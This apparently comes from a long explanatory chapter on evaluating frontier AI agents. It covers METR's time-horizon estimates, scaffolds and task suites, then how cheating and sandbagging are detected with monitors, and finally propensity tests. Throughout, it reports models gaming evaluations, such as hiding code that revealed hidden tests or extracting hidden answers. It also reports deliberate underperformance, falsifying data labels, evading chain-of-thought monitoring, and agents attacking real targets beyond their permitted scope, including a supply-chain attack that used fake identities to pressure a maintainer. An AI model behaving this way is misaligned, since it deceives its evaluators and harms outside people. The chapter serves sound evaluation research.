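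METR's estimate of 2 hours 40 minutes for the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The interval for 80% success is 9 to 80 minutes. If the slope of the success curve stays the same, the ends of the first interval imply success rates of about 18% and 43% on an eight-hour task.

The intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws task families at random from the suite, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws from the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task in the same way, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite, and METR says that this accounts for much of the uncertainty. The intervals don't include errors caused by a poor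 scaffold, a model that hides its abilities, or the differences between test tasks and real work.

All models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy suite would raise all their scores together. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the wide confidence intervals suggest. The absolute numbers are less stable. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed.

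### Getting the model to do its best

An agent can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the evaluator has set the agent up badly. Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, budget and sometimes further training. Poor elicitation is especially dangerous in risk assessment because it makes a capable model look safe.

METR's staff first run the new model on a small development set of tasks. They watch how it behaves, choose a scaffold, and fix failures unrelated to its ability before running the larger test set. Tuning the scaffold on the test tasks would fit it to those tasks and make the scores too high. The roughly 1,000 attempts should take about a day, but METR says that, with broken infrastructure and faulty tasks, the whole process typically takes at least one or two weeks.

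METR allowed Codex-Max 32 million tokens for each attempt, its largest budget up to then. The model needed more than usual partly because OpenAI's API did not let the scaffold request several alternative replies at once, so each action used more tokens. To check whether an even larger budget would help, METR recalculated the score at smaller budgets, counting attempts still unfinished at each limit as failures. The gains beyond 5 million tokens were modest. Other evaluators could easily run the same check, since it reuses existing attempts.

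The choice of scaffold made a larger difference. METR's own scaffold outperformed both Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its coding models, and a simple one that automatically condenses earlier work when it grows too long. The estimated time horizon was below one hour with Codex, against 2 hours 40 minutes with METR's scaffold. The comparison was preliminary and did not use exactly the same tasks, but a difference of this size shows why a time horizon measures a model and a scaffold together. An evaluator who relied on Codex, assuming that the developer's own tools must be the best, would have badly underestimated the model. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different style of work.

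Scaffolds do not always affect results so much. METR (2026) compared two testing platforms, its own Vivaria and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, on the original tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes on Vivaria and 78 on Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of 122 minutes on Vivaria and 164 on Inspect. These differences were small compared with the confidence intervals.

An evaluator also has to decide whether to account for repeated attempts. METR's score is a success rate for single attempts, but an agent in the real world may be able to try again. If Codex-Max had a 29% chance of completing an eight-hour task, it would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 82% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, as GPT-5 did. The rate over several attempts is the better guide when the agent can fail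 unnoticed and check its own work, but the single-attempt rate is better when one mistake would expose it.

METR's ordinary scores are closer to a lower bound on ability than to a maximum. Kwa and colleagues put two to three engineer-weeks into elicitation for each of two models, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made only minor changes, if any, for the others. More than 80% of successful attempts cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, so someone seeking better results could spend much more on those tasks and still pay less than the expert's fee.

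### Running out of tasks

A task suite can measure a model only if it contains tasks that the model fails. To find its suite's upper limit, METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. This agent's time horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes after METR removed seven tasks it considered faulty. METR warned that the figure overestimates the time horizon of any real agent, because it selects the luckiest result on every task and may include cheating. It was still adequate for showing that Codex-Max, with a time horizon of under three hours, was well within the suite's range in November 2025.

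In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This narrowed the confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then the strongest model METR had measured. The upper end fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and had estimated how long the others would take.

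The improvement did not last long. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and few remained that could show the limits of its abilities. METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that the measurement was very noisy. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of AI progress that winter was real or a statistical accident.

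In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement on X that weekend, including a post suggesting that AI was "taking off". The result cannot support that claim, since it shows only that the model is beyond the range the suite can measure reliably. By June the measurement problem was worse, with METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranging from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

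The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR study, which assumed that skilled work costs $150 an hour. At that rate, three attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $18,000, and some would probably fail. Evaluators may be tempted to estimate the times instead, but estimates are hardest to check on the long tasks that matter for the best models.

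METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report put the doubling time of the best models' time horizons at about 3.6 months. If that rate continues, doubling a suite's range would extend its useful life by less than four months.

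### Longer projects and open-ended challenges

Evaluators can also give a model a few large projects and have people judge the results. METR gave Codex-Max two projects that METR thought would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. One was a program that tells its user when and where to look at the stars, and the other was a text-based adventure game built to a written specification. The final model made two attempts at each project, and an earlier checkpoint made three at each. All ten attempts failed, although one at the stargazing program got notably further than GPT-5 had.

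The ten failures are consistent with METR's estimate but are not a severe test of it. The curve from the worked example predicts a success rate of only about 16% on 20-hour tasks. At that rate, ten independent attempts would all fail about 18% of the time, and attempts at the same project are not really independent. The projects were more useful for showing METR's staff how the attempts fell short, which a pass-or-fail score does not record.

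By the spring of 2026, some projects of this kind had become feasible for agents. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. According to METR's progress report for March to June 2026, agents could complete some of these tasks that would take people weeks. Recreating a program is unusually easy to check, because the agent can compare its version's output with the original's as often as needed. MirrorCode also leaves out deciding what the software should do, which is much of the work in designing new software.

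For its first risk report on whole companies, METR also set eight open-ended challenge tasks, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. METR concluded from these tasks, several benchmarks and information from the companies that agents could do days or weeks of expert work where progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. These weaknesses matter a great deal for loss of control because an agent hiding from its developer would need all three skills. A long time horizon on coding tasks would be poor evidence that it had them.

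### Testing the parts of self-replication

METR judged the risk of rogue replication from Codex-Max mostly by the model's general reliability on long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute has tested the abilities needed for replication more directly with RepliBench, published in April 2025. Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running there.

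Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models the institute tested. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of them even on the hardest versions. It could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but it struggled to pass companies' identity checks on customers and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication.

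Separate tests like these show which obstacles remain, but their results are hard to combine. An agent with an 80% chance at each of eight steps has only about a 17% chance of completing all eight if it cannot retry, so it can succeed at most of the steps and still fail the whole task. A human accomplice could, however, pass the identity checks for it. The results are also old. METR puts the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour, so its failures in 2025 are weak evidence that models capable of a week's work would also fail.

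### Tidy tasks and real work

The most common criticism of the time horizon is that its tasks are too tidy. They come with clear instructions and an automatic score, few penalize a single mistake, and none involve working with or against anyone else. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect by counting how many of 16 "messy" features, such as a changing environment or a resource that can run out, each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. The average was 3.2 and no task had more than 8, but they thought writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Among tasks of similar length, each additional feature lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points. Models improved at about the same pace on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, but this is weak evidence about real research because no task was as messy as writing a research paper.

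METR's update of November 2026 included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Some of the same models may be able to finish a week's programming, a contrast that a single time horizon would hide.

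METR has also tried measuring research ability in money. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is the cheaper choice. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that people need about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt to improve an already highly optimised version. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR regards its estimate of the human cost as very uncertain, and the experiment covers only one contest. Unlike a time horizon, however, an expenditure horizon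 accounts for partial progress and the cost of experiments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that METR's chart dramatically overstates the length of real research tasks that agents can do. He writes that between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete inside the company at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted. However, the data may understate progress if employees give agents harder work as the agents improve, and the companies choose what to publish.

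Still, Naam's evidence agrees with METR's experience. METR wrote in its Codex-Max report that agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. It therefore treated the time horizon as a rough upper limit on what agents could do in the real world. Such an overestimate does not undermine a finding that a model is too weak to be dangerous, but it would mislead a company that used the time horizon to decide how much work it could safely leave to an agent.

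## Checking whether a capability result can be trusted

A time horizon is calculated from a model's passes and failures on many tasks, most of which a program scores automatically. Some passes may come from cheating, and some failures may come from badly built tasks or from the model failing on purpose. METR looked for all three problems in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and no correction it tried raised the time horizon above about five hours. Seven months later, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating.

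### Cheating

METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) includes a simpler case, in which a model that had to make a training script run faster skipped the training and submitted a link to the original, untrained model.

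All of these can produce a good score, and the score alone doesn't show how the agent got it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) makes the same point about agents that do AI research, and concludes that only the full record of a run can show whether the agent cheated. An evaluation produces too many records for staff to read closely, so METR has another language model, called a monitor, read them first. Staff then review the runs that the monitor flags.

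For Codex-Max, METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to read 385 runs on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. It flagged 27, and reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. METR rescored those 14 as failures, which cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes and the upper end of the confidence interval from 10 hours to 6. (METR's report also gives the corrected estimate as 2 hours 40 or 42 minutes.)

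Disqualifying fewer than 4% of the runs changed the estimate by more than a quarter, probably because a model at this level passes few long tasks, so each of those passes greatly affects the curve. METR disqualified only cases it considered unambiguous and published the estimate with and without the disqualifications. A reader who thinks the reviewers were too strict can use the higher figure.

### What a monitor misses

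METR reported that the same monitor caught 95% of known cheating by other models, at a similar rate of false alarms. If it did as well on Codex-Max, it probably missed about one case. But the 95% figure is probably too high, because it covers only cheating that METR had already found. To find examples for MALT, METR looked for anomalous scores, searched for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and used some automated classification. This search could easily have missed an agent that cheated its way to an unremarkable score without using any of those words.

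False alarms are the other problem. In tests on MALT, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs when the threshold was set to flag 5% of honest ones. If a model cheated in 40 runs out of 1,000, such a monitor would catch 32 to 36 of them and also flag 48 honest runs. An evaluator who disqualified every flagged run without reading it would disqualify more honest runs than dishonest ones.

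A monitor also has to read text written by the agent it is judging, and that text may be untrue. The monitor prompts in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore mark everything the agent wrote as untrusted and require the monitor to check the agent's claims against a separate log of events. One version makes the monitor fill in a checklist of specific events before giving a score. The paper found that a more capable monitor was better at telling cheating from honest failure.

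Keeping the real scorer out of the agent's reach is safer. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gives each task two scorers. The agent can read one and, in some conditions, edit it. The other runs in an isolated container and recalculates the result on data the agent cannot obtain. This defeats an agent that rewrites its own score, but it would not necessarily catch one that gets a good result by a forbidden method, such as training a model on answers it was told not to use.

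Evaluators can also tell the model not to cheat, with mixed results. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and measured how often agents took them. Adding a rule to the prompt cut GPT-5.4's cheating rate from 62.2% to 37.8%, but one Claude model's rate fell only from 78.9% to 73.3%, which is within the margin of error. Kimi had the lowest average rate, at 20.8%, but its rate was 46.8% among runs in which it recorded at least one experiment, so the low average was due in large part to runs in which it did very little.

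Cheating rates differ so much between models that they can distort a ranking. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in tests by the startup Gray Swan. If a benchmark counted cheating as success, a model that cheats often could rank above a more capable one.

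### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same type of scaffold. It calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
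| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done about as well on these attempts as on its honest ones |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given | Exploiting the test is as good as doing the task |

An invented example shows how the same runs can give such different answers. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at four-hour tasks. It also makes ten attempts at 32-hour tasks, of which three are honest successes, three are honest failures and four are cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate at 32 hours is 30%, and a curve fitted to the two rates crosses 50% at about 14.5 hours, which is the model's time horizon. Leaving out the cheating gives three successes in six attempts and a time horizon of 32 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate at 32 hours is 70%, so the curve crosses 50% only beyond the longest tasks, at about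 840 hours.

In METR's real data, leaving out the cheating also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. This is why the interval for the middle figure is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

None of the assumptions in the table is very plausible. Counting an attempt as a failure when the model cheats can make the model look weaker than it is, because it may have been able to do the task honestly. In a risk assessment, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it. Leaving these attempts out probably makes the model look stronger than it is, if models cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but finding hidden source code does take some skill, which an agent trying to escape its developer's control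 could use.

METR did not consider any of the figures robust, because the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The highest figure was also far outside the range in which METR trusts its suite. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the measurement to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when a person is barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots. The article also notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But the standard method penalises models more when they cheat more, so that ranking may partly reflect how often each model cheated.

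The remedy would be to fix the tasks, explicitly forbid the exploits and run the long tasks again. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a second attempt might have produced less cheating. Instead of rerunning the tasks, METR used other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research.

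That judgement may well be right, but it is no longer based on METR's own measurement. The trend is also weak evidence on this point, because it cannot show whether a given model has departed from it.

### Faulty tasks

Failures also need checking, because many benchmarks reach a stage where the only unsolved tasks are broken or unfair. A model then appears to have reached the limit of its ability when the fault is in the test. METR found that some of the tasks an earlier checkpoint of Codex-Max had failed were ambiguous or required something the agent's setup did not provide. Removing seven of these tasks raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

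METR called this procedure highly biased because it covered only failures. Removing tasks a model failed will nearly always raise its score. A fair check would also look for tasks the model passed too easily, perhaps because the scorer accepted a poor answer. The removal raised GPT-5's time horizon by about the same proportion, 28%, so the faults had not made Codex-Max look weaker relative to its predecessor.

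METR also combined the two corrections that favour the model, counting cheating as success and leaving out the seven tasks. This gave an estimate of about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours. METR considered even this result far from concerning. Other evaluators could use the same check to see whether their conclusion would hold if several doubtful decisions were wrong in the same direction.

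METR's composite agent, which combines the best real result on every task, had already shown that a stronger model could score higher on the suite. This check takes little extra work once an evaluator has results from several models, but it does not prove that any particular unsolved task is fair.

Two months later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repaired the suite on a larger scale. It removed 15 of the 170 original tasks and updated 53 others, usually because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. These changes affected two-fifths of the tasks in a suite that METR had already used to assess several frontier models.

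Errors in the analysis can also distort a score. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting a regularization mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models, the ones METR most needed to measure, by up to 20%, but changed those of earlier models less.

### Looking for sandbagging

A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, may fail in ways that look ordinary. One possible sign is giving up early. In one MALT example, an agent abandoned a task after using only about half its token budget, although people and other models had shown that the task was possible. But METR warns that a model may give up early for entirely benign reasons.

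The raw chain of thought is more useful. On MALT, access to it was key to catching sandbagging but made little difference to how well monitors caught cheating, which tends to appear in an agent's code. For Codex-Max, METR examined 81 transcripts that included this reasoning. Staff read 30 in full, and a GPT-5 monitor read the other 51. The monitor flagged seven for sandbagging, but reviewers found that all were false alarms.

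The sample was small for the question, since only 20 of the 81 transcripts showed the later checkpoint working on RE-Bench, the kind of task that determined its score. Most of the others came from scenarios that test whether a model will misbehave or how well it can plan to subvert its overseers.

The monitor also missed some sandbagging, catching 79% of the artificial examples in MALT. If Codex-Max had sandbagged in one run in ten and the monitor caught it at the same rate, there would still be about a 19% chance of the monitor catching nothing in 20 runs.

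Real sandbagging could be harder to catch than those examples. METR had searched its existing runs for natural cases and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform. The model often mentioned its instructions, so METR had another model edit those mentions out. The examples are often obvious even after editing, and METR warns that some sandbagging may not be detectable from transcripts. The 79% therefore measures how well the monitor catches a model that was told to underperform, and a model with its own reason to do so might be more careful about what it wrote.

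Codex-Max's reasoning also contained odd phrases whose meaning is unclear, such as "code illusions". These are less worrying because METR had rewritten MALT's reasoning to make it vaguer, shorter or a mixture of languages, and the monitors did about as well as before. Newer models may be harder to monitor. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

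METR wrote that it might not find direct evidence of sandbagging even if Codex-Max was doing it, and it expected the model to recognise its tasks as tests fairly easily. It gave more weight to the fact that the score fitted the trend, METR's own impressions and other benchmarks, including one close to what OpenAI had probably trained the model to do well. METR also thought the model was too unreliable to carry out sophisticated sabotage.

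That last argument looks circular, since a sandbagging model would appear unreliable. METR answered that it had judged the model's likely reliability largely from experience with earlier models, which the new model could not have influenced. This reasoning works if each new model is a modest improvement on the last, but it would fail for a model that was far more capable than its predecessors and was hiding it, which is the case where a sandbagging check matters most.

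METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that the organisation has since improved its monitors and begun exploring how to measure a model's ability to reason about tampering with evaluations. This measurement could help because a model that cannot devise a plausible way to fool its evaluators is unlikely to be fooling them, although a model could sandbag on this test too.

### Checks that need the developer

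Some of these checks need nothing from the developer beyond ordinary access to the model. Others depend on information that only the developer has.

| Check | What the evaluator needs | What the evaluator takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing runs for cheating | Records of the agent's actions | Nothing from the developer |
| Removing faulty tasks and recalculating | Its own tasks and results | Nothing from the developer |
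| Building a composite agent | Its own results for several models | Nothing from the developer |
| Reading the reasoning for sandbagging | Raw chain of thought | That training did not push the model to hide its reasoning |
| Comparing with the developer's benchmark scores | Those scores | That the developer ran the tests properly and reported them fully |
| Comparing with the gain expected from more training | The developer's forecast | The forecast and the figures behind it |

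The checks for cheating and faulty tasks are therefore much more independent than the checks for sandbagging. All of these checks still take time, and before release the developer decides how much time the evaluator gets. METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to test its capabilities. With so few tasks, a single faulty one can affect a large part of the evidence.

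People with no access to an unreleased model can still check an evaluator's published analysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results without treating the human completion times as exact. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for people's failed attempts had a larger effect on individual time horizons, raising them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

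ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data. Evaluators could help outsiders make such checks by publishing results for each attempt, including the times of people who failed, even when they must keep the tasks secret.

### Questions to ask about a published score

- How many runs did the evaluator check for cheating, how many did it disqualify, and what would the score be if those runs counted as successes?
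- How often does the monitor miss cheating or sandbagging, and were the examples used to test it real or artificial?
- Did anyone read the failed runs, and how much does the score change without the faulty tasks?
- Does the estimate lie beyond the longest tasks that the model attempted honestly?
- Did the evaluator see the raw chain of thought from the runs that produced the score, or only from other runs?
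- Which of the checks rely on figures or statements that only the developer could supply?
- Would the conclusion be the same if every doubtful scoring decision had gone the other way?

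## Testing whether a model will act against instructions

A model that can escape its developer's control is a danger only if it tries to, or if someone makes it try. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it mainly tested capability, which it thought was still the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control. It expected alignment to matter more as models improve. To find out how a model will behave, an evaluator needs a propensity test, which gives the model a chance to misbehave and records whether it does.

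### How a propensity test is built

The evaluator sets the model a task, gives it an opportunity to misbehave, records its actions and reasoning, and applies a rule for what counts as misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a test of this kind. The tasks were hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a target and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI chose some of the hardest exercises and hid a second flag in a nearby system that the agent was not permitted to attack. It counted any substantial attack on that system as misbehaviour. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the system in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

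The task has to be hard, because an agent that can succeed honestly has little reason to cheat. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs, so it almost never got a flag by working honestly.

The scoring rule can change the result as much as the scenario does. In another of OpenAI's tests, a second model had just blocked one of Sol's commands and told it not to try anything similar. Sol disobeyed in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command. It exploited a weakness in the blocking system in only 0.3% of runs, so an evaluator who counted only those cases would report a rate about one-seventeenth as high.

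Rare behaviour also takes many runs to find. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. An evaluator who stopped after 100 runs would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. Apollo also ran 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified no labels. If the false labels had been random slips, about 34 of the control runs should have contained them, so Astra was probably responding to the reasons for and against falsifying.

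### Training a model not to deceive

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means secretly pursuing one's own goals while appearing to cooperate. It is hard to observe directly, so the researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

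OpenAI trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert actions before acting. The researchers tested the models on more than 180 scenarios across 26 evaluations that differed from the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

Some of this improvement may not carry over to real use, because a model that has learned to recognise tests would also show a lower rate of covert actions during testing. The models' reasoning often included statements that they might be in an alignment test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less likely.

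### 122 runs with live internet access

The UK AI Security Institute found its best-known evidence about propensity by accident. According to its *Incident Report*, in July 2026 it ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks to measure their hacking ability. It gave the models live internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems.

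In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people use). It tried to add the code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

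Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 instances of misbehavior, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs combined.

These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. A configuration error also made the task look impossible to some agents unless they went beyond its scope, although others misbehaved even with correct instructions.

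The rule was also open to dispute. OpenAI notes that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they could not, but did not explicitly tell them how they could use the internet. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. The access did make the attacks possible, but it cannot fully explain them, because agents took no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs.

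*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute then turned the accident into an experiment. The researchers took the agent's summary of its own work from just before the attack, added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation. They separately asked the model whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

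After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm real people. Yet even with 16 added facts, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on how the researchers worded the question, but an evaluator who had only interviewed these models would have judged them far too favorably.

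### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute used what it had learned from the July incident to design a propensity test. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, had a model write 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a difficult hacking exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access is on. Each scenario ran five times, with up to 200 turns per run and the classifiers again off. Other language models simulated the networks, websites and people, so nothing the agent did could reach a real system.

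Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of its runs. Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on fewer scenarios, never did. These rates include attempts that the simulated maintainer blocked, although Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes them as completed attacks. Some runs ended before the agent had got past an earlier obstacle, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

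OpenAI had already published results from an earlier round of the same testing in its system card. The institute improved the realism of the simulation between rounds, and the rounds may have counted misbehaviour slightly differently. Even so, the figures show how far a rate can move for one model:

| Runs with GPT-6 Astra | Instructions about scope | Runs with unsanctioned attacks |
|---|---|---|
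| Earlier round | Internet not mentioned | 60 of 499 (12%) |
| Earlier round | Internet more explicitly ruled out | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Later round, all scenarios | Permitted networks listed | 29.2% |
| Later round, the 10 scenarios that had provoked Astra most | Permitted networks listed | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Later round, the same 10 scenarios | The same, plus one line ruling out anything not listed | 4 of 49 (8%) |

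Adding one sentence cut the rate from 52% to 8%. A company deploying the model could use that finding directly, and it is more reliable than any single rate in the table because only the sentence changed. The remaining 8% is still worrying because the sentence left little room for misunderstanding.

Whether some of this behaviour counts as misbehaviour is debatable. In the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. The reply is standard in software for running agents, and Astra sometimes went ahead after writing that the message was probably automated, though a reader could blame the test for giving a misleading answer. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, so Astra was more careful in this respect,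 which a count of attacks alone would not show.

Different tests can rank the models in opposite orders. Sol behaved far worse than Astra in OpenAI's test with the second flag and in Apollo's labelling task, but Astra behaved worse in the institute's simulation. All three results can be correct. OpenAI did not train Astra on its flag test, but it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. What Astra learned from those tasks may not extend to an attack that starts on the open internet.

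These rates don't apply directly to ordinary use, because the evaluators chose scenarios likely to provoke misbehaviour. To get closer to ordinary use, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model continue them in a simulation. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 0.063% of Astra's continuations and 0.135% of Sol's. Applying the 29.2% rate to everyday programming would therefore greatly overestimate the risk. But the coding tasks would rarely put a model in a situation like the institute's, so the low rates can't reliably predict how it would behave in one.

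### When the model notices the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluators usually measure it by having another model search the chain of thought for signs of that recognition, then reporting the share of runs that contain them. In one experimental training run, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. In Apollo's tests, the rate was 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

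This method cannot detect a model that notices the test but writes nothing about it. According to OpenAI, Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, so a low count would be less reassuring for Astra than for Sol. Evaluators can also check how realistic the test looks. For its coding simulation, OpenAI showed a judge model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and the judge mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time. A judge that could not tell them apart would do so about 50% of the time.

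A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens a good result more than a bad one. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in every run but writes in half of them that it is probably being tested. It could be trustworthy, or it could behave well only when it thinks someone is watching. A bad result is harder to dismiss, because a model that knows it is being tested for good behaviour has little reason to misbehave. Apollo concluded that, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and the testing lasted only three days, its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

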